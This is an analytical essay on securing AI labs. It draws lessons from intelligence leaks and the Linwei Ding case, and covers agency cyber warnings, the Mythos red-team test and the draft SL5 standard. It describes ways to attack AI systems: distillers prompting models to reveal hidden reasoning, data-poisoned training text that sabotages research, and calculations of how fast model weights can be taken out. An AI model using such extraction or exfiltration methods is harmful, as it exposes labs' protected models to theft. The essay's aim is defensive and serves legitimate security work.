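Jack Teixeira, a young airman, maintained classified computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He needed access to the machines but not to the intelligence on them. From early 2022 he posted secret material, including details of the war in Ukraine, to a chat group on Discord. Attorney General Merrick Garland thought he was trying to impress his friends in the group.

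The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes what Jack Teixeira's unit knew. In July or August 2022 a colleague saw him reading intelligence reports. In September another saw him copying from one onto a sticky note. His superiors told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what he had written or whether he obeyed. In October he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing and seemed to be quoting top secret material. His superiors ordered him to stop. In January 2023 a colleague caught him reading intelligence again.

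Supervisors wrote memos about three of these incidents and kept them within the squadron. When they finally spoke to security officials, they played down the problem and did not hand over the memos. The inspector general found that three people had deliberately failed to report what they knew because they feared security officials might "overreact". He estimated that a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months.

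The unit also encouraged computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered, which made it unclear how much of what they could see they needed to know. At night Teixeira was sometimes alone for hours in part of the building, and nothing monitored what staff printed. The background check for his clearance had turned up some negative information, but the officials who approved him did not pass it on to his unit.

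The leak became public in April 2023, after other users spread his pictures across the internet, and the FBI arrested him within days. The Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* says he had run hundreds of searches for classified documents unrelated to his job. Software could have flagged those searches without help from his supervisors. At a later court-martial, he pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and received a dishonourable discharge but no more time in prison, according to ABC News' *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice at court-martial*.

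### Why the controls kept failing

The agencies mostly knew what to do. The NSA had a policy on locking server racks, and Teixeira's unit had a duty to report him. The CIA is a partial exception, because its rules did not require it to monitor the network that Schulte used. But its leaders knew from earlier leaks elsewhere in the government that such networks needed monitoring, and they had been slow to extend it.

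The people doing the work usually had a good reason to put security second. CIA programmers were under pressure to produce new tools. Air National Guard commanders concentrated on clearances and access, which the unit needed to function, and neglected inspections, which it could postpone. The NSA told its auditors that it had to balance security against mission needs that changed daily. AI labs face similar pressures, because researchers want to start experiments quickly and share results freely. A lab's training clusters resemble the CIA's mission systems, and a lab could easily monitor office laptops closely while leaving the security of its clusters to the teams that use them.

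The agencies also tended to learn of their losses from outsiders. The CIA found out from WikiLeaks, and the NSA learned that its tools had been taken when the Shadow Brokers advertised them. Public cases exaggerate this pattern, because agencies seldom publicise the thefts they stop, and leakers who want publicity eventually make their thefts known. But an agency that discovers leakers only when they publish has probably missed some thieves who kept quiet.

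Snowden and Teixeira looked after computers, and Schulte had worked as an administrator as well as a programmer. Administrators are easy to overlook when an organisation lists who knows its secrets, because their job doesn't require knowing them. An AI lab should count its cluster administrators among the people who can take the weights, unless encryption or a locked-down interface actually prevents them from doing so.

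### Stolen tools and stolen weights

The Soviet Union needed years to build an atomic bomb even with stolen documents, but North Korea and Russia were able to use EternalBlue almost at once. Anyone with enough chips could also run stolen model weights at once. A thief can pass copies of an exploit or model weights to others with worse intentions.

Some of the differences favour the owner of a model. A hacking tool fits on a memory stick and runs on a laptop, but the most capable models need costly hardware, so most criminals would be unable to run a stolen one. Models also go out of date as better ones appear.

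A stolen model is worse in other ways. Microsoft could fix the flaw behind EternalBlue and protect every computer that installed the update, but a lab has no equivalent way to disable a stolen model. Hacking tools also leave traces on victims' machines, which is how researchers recognised EternalBlue inside WannaCry, whereas a foreign government could run a stolen model in its own data centre for years without anyone outside noticing. A model that is good at hacking could also help find new flaws after the known ones were fixed.

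Insiders still steal hacking tools. Peter Williams, the general manager of a U.S. defense contractor, took at least eight components of such tools from his employer's secure network between 2022 and 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He sold them to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government, and received $1.3 million. He kept dealing with the broker even after the FBI had interviewed him about the theft. The company had built the tools for the United States and selected allies, much as a lab might build a model it considers too dangerous to sell widely. Controls that a general manager can override, or that his staff hesitate to apply to him, would not have helped, so a second approver must not report to the first.

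### How long a model takes to leave

The size of a model gives its owner an advantage that the makers of hacking tools lack. A file of S bytes contains 8S bits, so over a connection that carries r bits per second it takes at least

t = 8S / r

seconds to leave. For a model of 2 terabytes, 8S is 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, a normal speed inside a data centre, the transfer takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, typical of a home connection, it takes 44 hours.

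| What leaves | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2-terabyte model | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| 180 gigabytes, the CIA's lowest estimate for Vault 7 | 2.4 minutes | 4 hours | 17 days |
| 100 megabytes of documents | Under a second | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| A page describing a training method | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

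A security team is unlikely to spot and stop a theft that takes 27 minutes on a Sunday night, but it has a fair chance if the theft takes 44 hours and the team is watching. A limit on outgoing data therefore gives defenders more time, but other controls are still needed to detect and stop the theft.

A lab can set the limit very low on servers that only answer customers' questions, because text takes up little space. Suppose one such server produces 5,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each. It needs to send only 20 kilobytes a second, and at that rate sending 2 terabytes would take more than three years. But a large lab might have 2,000 of these servers, which together could send 2 terabytes in 14 hours, so the lab also has to monitor their combined output.

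Training clusters are harder to restrict. Engineers regularly move whole models between data centres, and a limit that blocked those transfers would stop the lab's work. Two-person approval works well here because the transfers are large and rare enough for someone to check each one.

The Vault 7 case offers some evidence that large amounts of data can be harder to steal. The CIA's task force concluded, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the finished versions of the agency's tools. One reason it gave was that the folder held several terabytes, which "made it harder to export". But the folder was also better protected than the rest of the data, so its size may not have mattered much.

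Martin's 50 terabytes show the limits of the argument. Over about twenty years, he needed to take home an average of only 7 gigabytes a day. A pocket-sized drive now holds an entire 2-terabyte model, so network limits won't stop someone who can plug a drive into the right machine. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse copy could also compress the model first.

Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights. As the last row of the table shows, any limit that lets staff send email would also let out a page of text. A lab can still use logs to see who opened a document, and it can block removable drives to stop somebody from taking a whole library of documents. Beyond that, it has to rely on vetting its staff and dividing knowledge among them.

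### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a software engineer, in 2019 to work on the programs that run its AI data centres. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's specialised AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. He took no model weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages, which would take seconds to send.

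Meanwhile a Chinese start-up offered him a job as its chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in Shanghai. In a document shared with a chat group, his company wrote that it had experience with Google's platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google had many of the controls that the agencies lacked. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google restricted these secrets to staff whose jobs involved them, logged transfers to outside storage, and used software and human analysts to look for suspicious activity. But Ding's job entitled him to open the files, and for a year none of these systems caught him.

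Google noticed him in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had permanently deleted everything. Google let him keep his access. It did not search his full network history until three weeks later, after he had resigned and the company had learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of another company. Google then discovered the earlier uploads.

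The evidence had been in Google's logs for up to 19 months. Trial evidence showed that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer after signing the statement and less than two weeks before he resigned. If Google had searched his history at the first alert, it could have called in the FBI before he downloaded them. The search was apparently quick, and a lab could run one automatically whenever an employee sends protected files to a private account.

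A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. The trade secret convictions stood, though Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

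On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

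Teixeira got 15 years for leaking classified documents to a chat group. When someone steals an AI lab's unclassified secrets, prosecutors usually have to rely on trade-secret law. Sentences under that law can still be long: Williams got more than seven years. But an engineer considering a lucrative offer from abroad could look at Ding's case and conclude that the penalty for getting caught is bearable. If Chhabria was right that Ding's theft was feeble, Google's controls should also have caught it much sooner.

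## Defending networks and warning of attacks

Linwei Ding had access to Google's files as an employee, but a foreign state's hackers try to steal similar files without recruiting an insider. AI labs already pay private security firms to keep them out. Those firms have software on millions of customers' computers, so when they see a new attack on one customer, they can look for it on all the others. Intelligence agencies don't have this visibility into American companies, so their help is useful only where they know or can do something the firms can't.

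### What an agency can add

An intelligence agency can spy on attackers by breaking into their computers. A security firm may not legally do this to a foreign hacking group, and normally learns of an attack from traces on a victim's machines. In 2014 the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, broke into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian state hacking group, according to a 2018 investigation by the newspaper *de Volkskrant* and the television programme *Nieuwsuur*. The AIVD also took over a security camera near the hackers' office and could compare visitors' faces with those of known Russian spies. That November, the Dutch warned the Americans while the group was attacking the US State Department.

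Agencies also know about unpublished attack methods, partly because they use them. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in the way Windows checked digital signatures, and Microsoft fixed it. But the NSA had earlier spent years keeping secret the flaw that its hacking tool EternalBlue exploited. An AI lab can't know whether the agency will report a flaw in the lab's software or keep it secret, because the flaw may also be useful against foreign targets.

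The third advantage is a red team that attacks as a state would. In an essay published by IFP, a think tank, researchers behind RAND's security levels propose that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every three months. The teams would use unpublished flaws, break into buildings, deceive staff and start some tests with an employee's login. The researchers argue that commercial testers cannot replicate the most advanced state techniques. That is true of unpublished flaws, but good commercial teams can also deceive staff. The agencies may also hold back their best techniques, since using one on a lab's network could reveal it to the lab's monitoring software.

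The best-known precedent is Eligible Receiver, an exercise in June 1997 in which an NSA red team of a few dozen people played hackers working for North Korea and attacked the Defense Department's networks without warning the defenders. The rules allowed the team to use only publicly available tools. Within days it had broken into systems at the Pentagon and at Pacific Command in Hawaii, partly by guessing passwords and by phoning staff and pretending to be technicians. The team also sent false messages, which made officers doubt what was on their screens, and very few people reported anything wrong.

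Eligible Receiver convinced senior officials of a danger when written reports had not, but repairs took longer. In February 1998 two Californian teenagers, helped by an Israeli hacker, broke into military computers through a known flaw, and the Defense Department didn't set up a unit to coordinate its network defence until that December. For an AI lab, the exercise supports starting with ordinary testers, because a lab that fails against public tools doesn't yet need the NSA to demonstrate secret ones.

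### How a warning reaches a company

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages showing that foreign hackers have an AI engineer's password and plan to copy files at the weekend. An analyst first has to identify the target, since the messages may contain only a nickname or an IP address. Privacy rules normally require the agency to hide the names of Americans and American companies in its reports, so a reader elsewhere in government may have to ask which company is the target.

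The officers who collected the intelligence then have to agree to release it. They will worry that if the lab reacts too quickly, the hackers will change their passwords and servers and the agency will no longer be able to monitor them. So they write a version for people without security clearances, called a tear line, that leaves out how the agency got the information. The original might name the engineer, the hackers and the day, while the tear line might only identify a server as associated with malicious activity. The lab can block that server, but it won't know which password to change.

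The FBI or CISA usually delivers the warning, and someone at the company has to believe it. In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee to say that hackers linked to Russia had broken into at least one of its computers. He was put through to the help desk. According to *The New York Times*, the contractor who took the call wasn't sure the caller was really from the FBI, made a quick search and found nothing. The agent called repeatedly over the following weeks. For months the FBI relied on the phone, though its office was about half a mile away. The committee's leaders didn't learn how serious the break-in was until April 2016, which left the hackers seven months after the first warning to steal emails.

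A lab could avoid that failure with little effort by telling the FBI, CISA and the NSA whom to call at any hour and agreeing how each side will prove its identity. IFP's essay also recommends faster clearances for key staff so that they can hear the full warning. This would only partly help, because a cleared security chief is not allowed to pass classified details to the uncleared engineers who run the network. The chief could order them to change a password without explaining why, but more people would need to know what to look for to search properly for intruders. The agency would do more good by declassifying the few details that defenders can act on.

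### The Collaboration Center

The NSA set up its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020 to shorten this route. The AI Security Center is part of it. Much of its work is unclassified, so its analysts can talk directly to companies' security staff. One of its free services for defence contractors checks every web address that a company's computers try to reach and blocks the known malicious ones. Another scans the company's systems from the internet, as a hacker would, and reports weaknesses.

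Roughly a thousand organisations had joined the center by 2024, according to the NSA. The defence industry has more than 100,000 companies, so the center was reaching about one in a hundred.

The agency counts members and blocked connections, which measure how busy the center is. It does not appear to have published a comparison of break-ins at member firms and similar non-member firms. The center could make one by admitting applicants in randomly chosen batches and checking whether those admitted first suffered fewer break-ins while the others waited.

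The address filter is probably most useful against attackers who reuse their servers, as criminal gangs often do. A state running a top-priority operation can set up new servers for a single target, and those won't be on any list until someone discovers them. So the NSA's ready-made services would help a lab most at the lower security levels. A lab that wants help against the strongest states needs intelligence about the specific attackers targeting it.

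### The warning about distillation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese firms were copying American models through distillation, and named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that, according to the agencies, Moonshot had drawn on 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

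According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said the companies avoided detection by spreading requests over fraudulent accounts and sending them through cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying details. If a lab blocked one route, the traffic switched automatically to another. In some requests, the companies asked a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, to extract reasoning that the lab kept hidden.

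Much of this can't have surprised the labs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, among others, and Anthropic accused Alibaba at around the same time. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reported that the White House promised that month to alert AI companies to such threats. Commentators at Lawfare were "underwhelmed" by the specific actions the White House offered. The advisory followed more than four months later. The agencies may have warned the labs privately before then, but in the public record the companies raised the alarm first.

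The labs hold the logs of these requests, so much of the evidence probably came from them. The agencies could still add to it by combining evidence from different labs, since each company sees only its own traffic and an operator blocked by Anthropic may turn to OpenAI. Intelligence could also show what Beijing knew, but the agencies concluded only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on the country's AI development.

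The agencies also suggested that labs secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that an ordinary customer would unknowingly get worse answers with every false alarm. That would be serious for someone using the model for medical or engineering work. Blocking the account would at least give an innocent customer a decision to appeal.

### Break-ins at the government's own systems

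In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most of the government's background checks, disclosed that hackers had stolen its files. US officials blamed China. The hackers took background investigation records on 21.5 million people, with details of their debts, drug use and foreign contacts, as well as 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The office's inspector general had warned for years that its security was poor.

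The office lost the files despite a timely warning. The Department of Homeland Security had told it in March 2014 that hackers were in its network. Staff watched one intruder for two months and removed it in May, but a second had just entered with a contractor's stolen login. They did not notice that one until April 2015.

The Office of Personnel Management isn't an intelligence agency, but the theft of its files hurt the intelligence agencies badly because the files described their staff. Proposals to give AI researchers security clearances carry a similar risk. Each applicant would have to hand over the same kind of information, and a government database of the people who guard the most advanced models would greatly help a foreign recruiter find targets.

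The SolarWinds intrusion is stronger evidence against the agencies' ability to warn of attacks. Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the update from March 2020 onward. The hackers then broke further into the customers that interested them most, around 100 companies and nine federal agencies, including the departments of the Treasury, State and Homeland Security.

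A private security firm, FireEye, discovered the operation that December after the hackers had broken into its own network. Its system had flagged a new phone registered to an employee's account. A member of staff asked the employee, who knew nothing about the phone, and the firm investigated and traced the intrusion to Orion. The government's detection system, which looks mainly for known attacks, had missed the operation for months.

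The SolarWinds hackers used servers inside the United States, where the NSA has little authority to spy. General Paul Nakasone, then its director, told senators in 2021 that the agency couldn't see all the dots. A foreign service attacking an AI lab can also rent American servers. The NSA might still catch it by watching the hackers in their own country, but it evidently didn't catch the SolarWinds hackers that way, or not in time.

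In November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) discovered a breach of a system they use to analyse public and commercial information. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes a source who said the hackers had not reached classified networks, and mentions other recent intrusions at the FBI and the NSA. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the disruption was over.

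An adviser at Huntress, a security company, told Starks that such a system can still reveal what analysts are searching for. The breach should also concern AI labs. Few of their staff have clearances, so if a lab tells an agency about its weak points, at least some of that correspondence will probably be on unclassified systems. The lab should ask where the agency will keep the correspondence and for how long, and should send a full list of unrepaired flaws only to people who need it.

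### Senator Warner's remark

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing that an AI model, Anthropic's Mythos, had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and Cyber Command. Social media users soon turned the remark into a claim that AI had hacked the NSA.

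It was a test that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run together, an official told the Associated Press in a report KIRO 7 carried as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours, but the official said this did not mean that it had been able to exploit them in that time. Finding a flaw is much easier than exploiting it, so this is a much smaller claim than Warner's. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

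Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later warned against taking the remark literally. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, he thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out the caveats. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of new models, which gave him a reason to choose the most dramatic version.

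Experts also differed on how exceptional Mythos was. More than 100 security specialists, who wanted the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, wrote that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Britain's AI Security Institute judged it substantially better at hacking than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web (2026). Both views could be right if other models were nearly as good.

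The public doesn't know which systems the testers examined or whether they began with a login. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so a test that starts inside one skips the hardest step, getting in. Even in the official's modest version, the agencies' most sensitive systems contained flaws that their own staff had missed. That is a good reason to use red teams with AI tools, and the labs have the best access to such tools.

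### New duties and fewer staff

The agencies took on this work after losing many people. President Trump dismissed the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, and the agency had no permanent head until the Senate confirmed Rudd in March 2026. According to The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026), the vote was 71 to 29, and some senators objected that Rudd, a special forces officer, had no direct experience in signals intelligence or cyber operations. In 2025 the agency also set out to cut about 2,000 civilian staff, and Nextgov reported in December that it had met the target.

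CISA had lost about a third of its staff by June 2026, and it was weak in the regions as well as at headquarters. Five of its ten regions had only acting directors, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The administration proposed cutting more than $700 million from the agency's next budget, while the agency was making about 200 job offers. Warner is a Democrat and a critic of the cuts, but anyone in the agency could easily correct these figures. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, head of security at the software company Palantir, as CISA's director.

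The weakened CISA also had no access to Mythos as of April, although the NSA was already using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but staff can't learn from a briefing which hospital or power company systems the model could break into.

In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence (DNI), announced that she would cut her office's staff by more than 40%. Her plan closed the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, a small unit that combined agencies' reports on foreign hackers, and moved its work elsewhere. Her successor, Jay Clayton, now runs both the smaller DNI's office and the White House's AI task force.

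Nearly a quarter of the bureau's agents were working on immigration enforcement, according to figures the FBI gave Warner in 2025. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has also dismissed a number of experienced agents since taking over in February 2025. A counterintelligence investigation inside an AI lab could occupy a team for months, and the bureau would have to take those agents off other work.

Headcounts alone don't show that the agencies will do this job badly. A few dozen good analysts could serve a handful of labs, and the NSA may well have kept its best people for such a prominent task. But warnings rely on people who know whom to call, and replacing them takes years. The labs are making the shortage worse by hiring from the agencies.

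### A standard for AI data centres

A lab can reduce its dependence on warnings by making its systems harder to steal from. The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 contains a technical design for resisting attacks by the strongest states. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

American agencies discuss and store their most sensitive secrets in specially built rooms, and the standard applies the same rules to every place where someone can access a lab's protected models. These areas, called Red Zones, have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, soundproofing, and no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. The standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones.

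Shielding keeps the equipment's radio signals inside these areas. The racks holding the most important models get a second layer that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. For lines between sites, the standard follows the NSA's "Rule of Two" and puts two encryption devices from different manufacturers one after the other, so that a spy who finds a flaw in one still has to defeat the other.

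Thiergart and colleagues add an inner network, called a Weight Enclave, to protect the model weights. The outer network is already cut off from the internet, and the enclave has only a narrow connection to the outer network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so copying a model would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt.

The draft standard sets no figure for this limit, but one is easy to calculate. If sending out a 2-terabyte model must take at least five years, the connection can carry no more than about 100,000 bits per second. At four bytes per token, the enclave can send out roughly 3,200 tokens a second in total. Suppose the lab runs 10,000 copies of the model as automated researchers, each writing 50 tokens a second. Together they would write 500,000 tokens a second, more than 150 times the limit. The lab would have to keep most of that text inside the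 enclave, and the standard suggests removing the models' intermediate reasoning and sending out only results or experiment plans.

This design suits a lab that uses its best model for its own research, which is the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. It also largely settles whether a lab could serve its protected models to the public, a question Thiergart left open in 2025. Under this draft, a lab could not do so, but it could sell weaker models from other systems.

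The enclave would also slow ordinary development and some safety research. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write code there interactively. Researchers who study a model's inner workings often look at one result and immediately try something else, but in the enclave they would have to wait for any new code to be tested and signed.

In many systems, the ordinary processor that manages an AI chip can read the chip's memory, so a hacker who controls the processor can reach the weights. The standard requires the chip to refuse that access, decrypt data only internally, and prove that it is running approved software. The chip must also prevent attackers from extracting data by combining approved operations that are harmless on their own. Current chips don't meet all these requirements, and manufacturers need years to change a design.

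### Questions the standard leaves open

A network cut off from the internet is still exposed to whatever the lab deliberately brings in. Training text could contain hidden instructions that corrupt a model or sabotage its research. Under the standard, the lab holds outside data in a separate area until software has screened it, and people review suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not enough to stop sophisticated attackers, so this part of the design depends on research that nobody has done yet.

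They also don't know whether a state could defeat the encrypted links between distant sites. For now, the standard forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires staff to carry large amounts of data on encrypted drives. That may make it impossible to train one model across several data centres in the usual way, because the sites have to exchange huge updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange a day.

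Someone also has to check that a lab has built all this properly. The government accredits its own secure rooms, but the draft lets the lab's chief security officer or site manager certify the lab's own work. It lists as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The agencies' record suggests it gives little. The NSA marked repairs as complete when they weren't, and the CIA network behind the Vault 7 leak had passed its security review. A state-level red team from outside the lab would judge this better, and attacking other people's networks is the part of this work the agencies do best.

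## Running large technical projects in secret

Nobody has yet built a data centre to the draft SL5 standard, and building one would be a large engineering project. American agencies have run big technical projects in secret since the 1950s. Some of the early ones went very well, but several later ones wasted years and, in the worst case, billions of dollars.

### The U-2

In 1954 the United States had little reliable information about Soviet bombers and missiles. Kelly Johnson, an engineer at Lockheed, had proposed a light, unarmed plane that could photograph the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet, out of reach of Soviet fighters. The Air Force turned him down. According to an internal CIA history (1992), a group of scientists, including Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, then took the idea to President Dwight Eisenhower. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, was reluctant to take on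 the project because he thought his agency's job was to run human agents. Eisenhower gave it to him anyway, because he thought sending military pilots over the Soviet Union would legally be an act of war.

The CIA signed a preliminary contract with Lockheed for the plane that became the U-2 on 22 December 1954. The plane took off by accident during a runway test on 1 August 1955 and made its first planned flight three days later. The CIA's *Developing the U-2*, a less heavily censored copy of one chapter of the agency's history of the program, gives a fixed price of $22.5 million for 20 aircraft, with the Air Force supplying the engines. Lockheed eventually charged about $19 million, or 16% less.

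The CIA told Lockheed's Kelly Johnson what the U-2 had to do and let him decide how to build it. Johnson began with 25 people and later had 81, while the CIA's headquarters office for the project had 25. He put his engineers within 50 feet of the assembly line. When the mechanics ran into trouble, the engineers met them at the drafting tables and pencilled a correction on the drawings, usually within hours. Johnson also saved money by building much of the plane with tooling from an existing fighter. James Baker, who designed the lenses, needed about a year to make a new camera, so he adapted an Air Force one for the first flights.

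Secrecy sped up some of this work. The law let the CIA's director spend money without the usual vouchers, so the agency could skip competitive bidding. *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51* (Richelson, 2013) recounts that Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, posted a cheque for $1.25 million to Johnson's home to keep the work going before the formal contract was ready. This worked because Johnson was honest and very good at his job, but with a worse contractor the same freedom could have hidden a disaster.

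Secrecy also limited what the CIA's own analysts could do with the U-2's photographs, because the agency often restricted their use by putting them in a new compartment. Suppliers noticed odd orders. A company whose altimeters went up to 45,000 feet wondered why Lockheed wanted one for 80,000, and security officers had to invent a story about rocket planes. The plane's special fuel used so much of an ingredient in Shell's fly spray that it caused a national shortage of the spray. Soviet radar tracked the U-2 on its first flights over the Soviet Union in July 1956, so the secrecy mainly kept the flights from the public.

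### Twelve failures in a row

In February 1958 Eisenhower approved CORONA, a satellite that would photograph the Soviet Union and drop the film in a capsule for an aircraft to catch in mid-air. Bissell ran this project too. *CORONA*, a history by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which buys and operates American spy satellites, records twelve failed missions, with faults in rockets, satellites and recovery equipment. The thirteenth mission worked, but it was a test and carried no film.

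CORONA returned its first pictures in August 1960. That mission covered 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. The program was supposed to be a stopgap, but the government flew 145 missions over almost twelve years and improved the resolution of the pictures from about 40 feet to between 5 and 7. The photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans had feared.

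The press had already linked an Air Force satellite programme to spying, so Eisenhower had the Air Force pretend to cancel the part that used film and secretly moved it to the CIA, where it became CORONA. The government didn't declassify CORONA until 1995, when it also declassified some 800,000 images, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*.

CORONA's twelve failures would probably have ended the programme if officials had had to defend it in public every year. It deserved to survive, because each failure exposed a particular fault that the engineers could fix, and nobody could mistake an empty capsule for a success. But secrecy would have protected a hopeless project just as well.

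### Beria's bomb

After Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, the head of his security police, in charge of building a Soviet atomic bomb. Beria's scientists tested it on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, CIA analysts who had not heard about the test still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet atomic bomb project, could commandeer almost anything, including prisoners to build the plants. The CIA estimated in 1950 that the project employed at least 330,000 people, most of them miners. Beria distrusted his own scientists and let only a few see the reports from spies in America, which he used to check everyone else's work. Physicists who had not seen the reports therefore spent time rediscovering what Soviet intelligence already knew. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's best physicists, complained to Stalin about Beria's methods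 and left the project within months of its start.

The Soviet team also had its own bomb design, which was lighter than the American one and nearly twice as powerful. It did not test that design until 1951, because Beria and his chief scientists wanted the first test to use a design they knew would work. This was understandable, given what might have happened to them if the test had failed.

Workers and neighbours suffered greater harm. In 1949 the average worker at the first Soviet plutonium reactor received a radiation dose more than 15 times today's annual limit for American workers. The plant also dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. The government kept the contamination secret for about four decades.

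No AI company could run a project like this, and its staff would leave if it tried. The CIA's mistake is more relevant today. A state that has stolen a working design and gives the project absolute priority can finish years before foreign analysts expect.

### A satellite that was too cheap

In September 1999 the NRO chose Boeing to build its next generation of imaging satellites, a programme called the Future Imagery Architecture. Lockheed had led this kind of work for more than 40 years. According to Aviation Week's *1999*, Boeing had offered twice the performance at half the cost. Six years later the cost had risen from $6 billion to at least $15 billion, and the optical satellites were at least five years late. The government gave the optical work back to Lockheed. The radar satellites, the other part of the programme, eventually reached orbit.

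The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, gives a lower figure of nearly $10 billion for a project that should have cost $5 billion to $7 billion to develop. The lower figure may refer to money already spent, while the higher figure includes the cost of finishing. The NRO's accounts are secret, so outsiders can't resolve the difference.

In the Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003), a panel of experienced engineers and managers warned officials that the programme was "significantly underfunded and technically flawed". They thought it could not succeed in its existing form, but that more money, a new schedule and an independent review might save it. The government cancelled the optical satellites two years later.

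The panel found that competitive bidding encouraged unrealistic bids. The existing contractor knew what the work really cost, so a newcomer could promise more for less, and existing contractors had lost more than 90% of recent competitions. The government then often cut its budget to match the winning bid. At signing, the likely cost growth for most programmes was 50 to 100%. At that rate, a $6 billion contract would end up costing $9 billion to $12 billion, even without unusual problems.

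Things then got worse during the work, as more and more users of satellite pictures added requirements. The government had given up much of its engineering oversight in the 1990s, and many programme managers stayed less than two years. Some avoided reporting serious problems, and others found that their superiors didn't want to hear about them. The Defense Science Board panel recommended budgets with an 80% chance of being enough, including a reserve of 20 to 25%.

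Robert Kohler, a former director of the CIA's development and engineering office, says the agency used to be better at running large technical projects in secret. In a 2025 letter to the agency's journal, he recalls that his office was known for finishing on time and within budget. He may be biased in favor of his own office, but others in the field shared his view that the agencies had lost this skill. In 2006 he had written an article about the loss with Ed Nowinski, another CIA veteran. Nowinski had run the Future Imagery Architecture for Boeing, and his experience was evidently not enough to make the project succeed.

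### Three software projects

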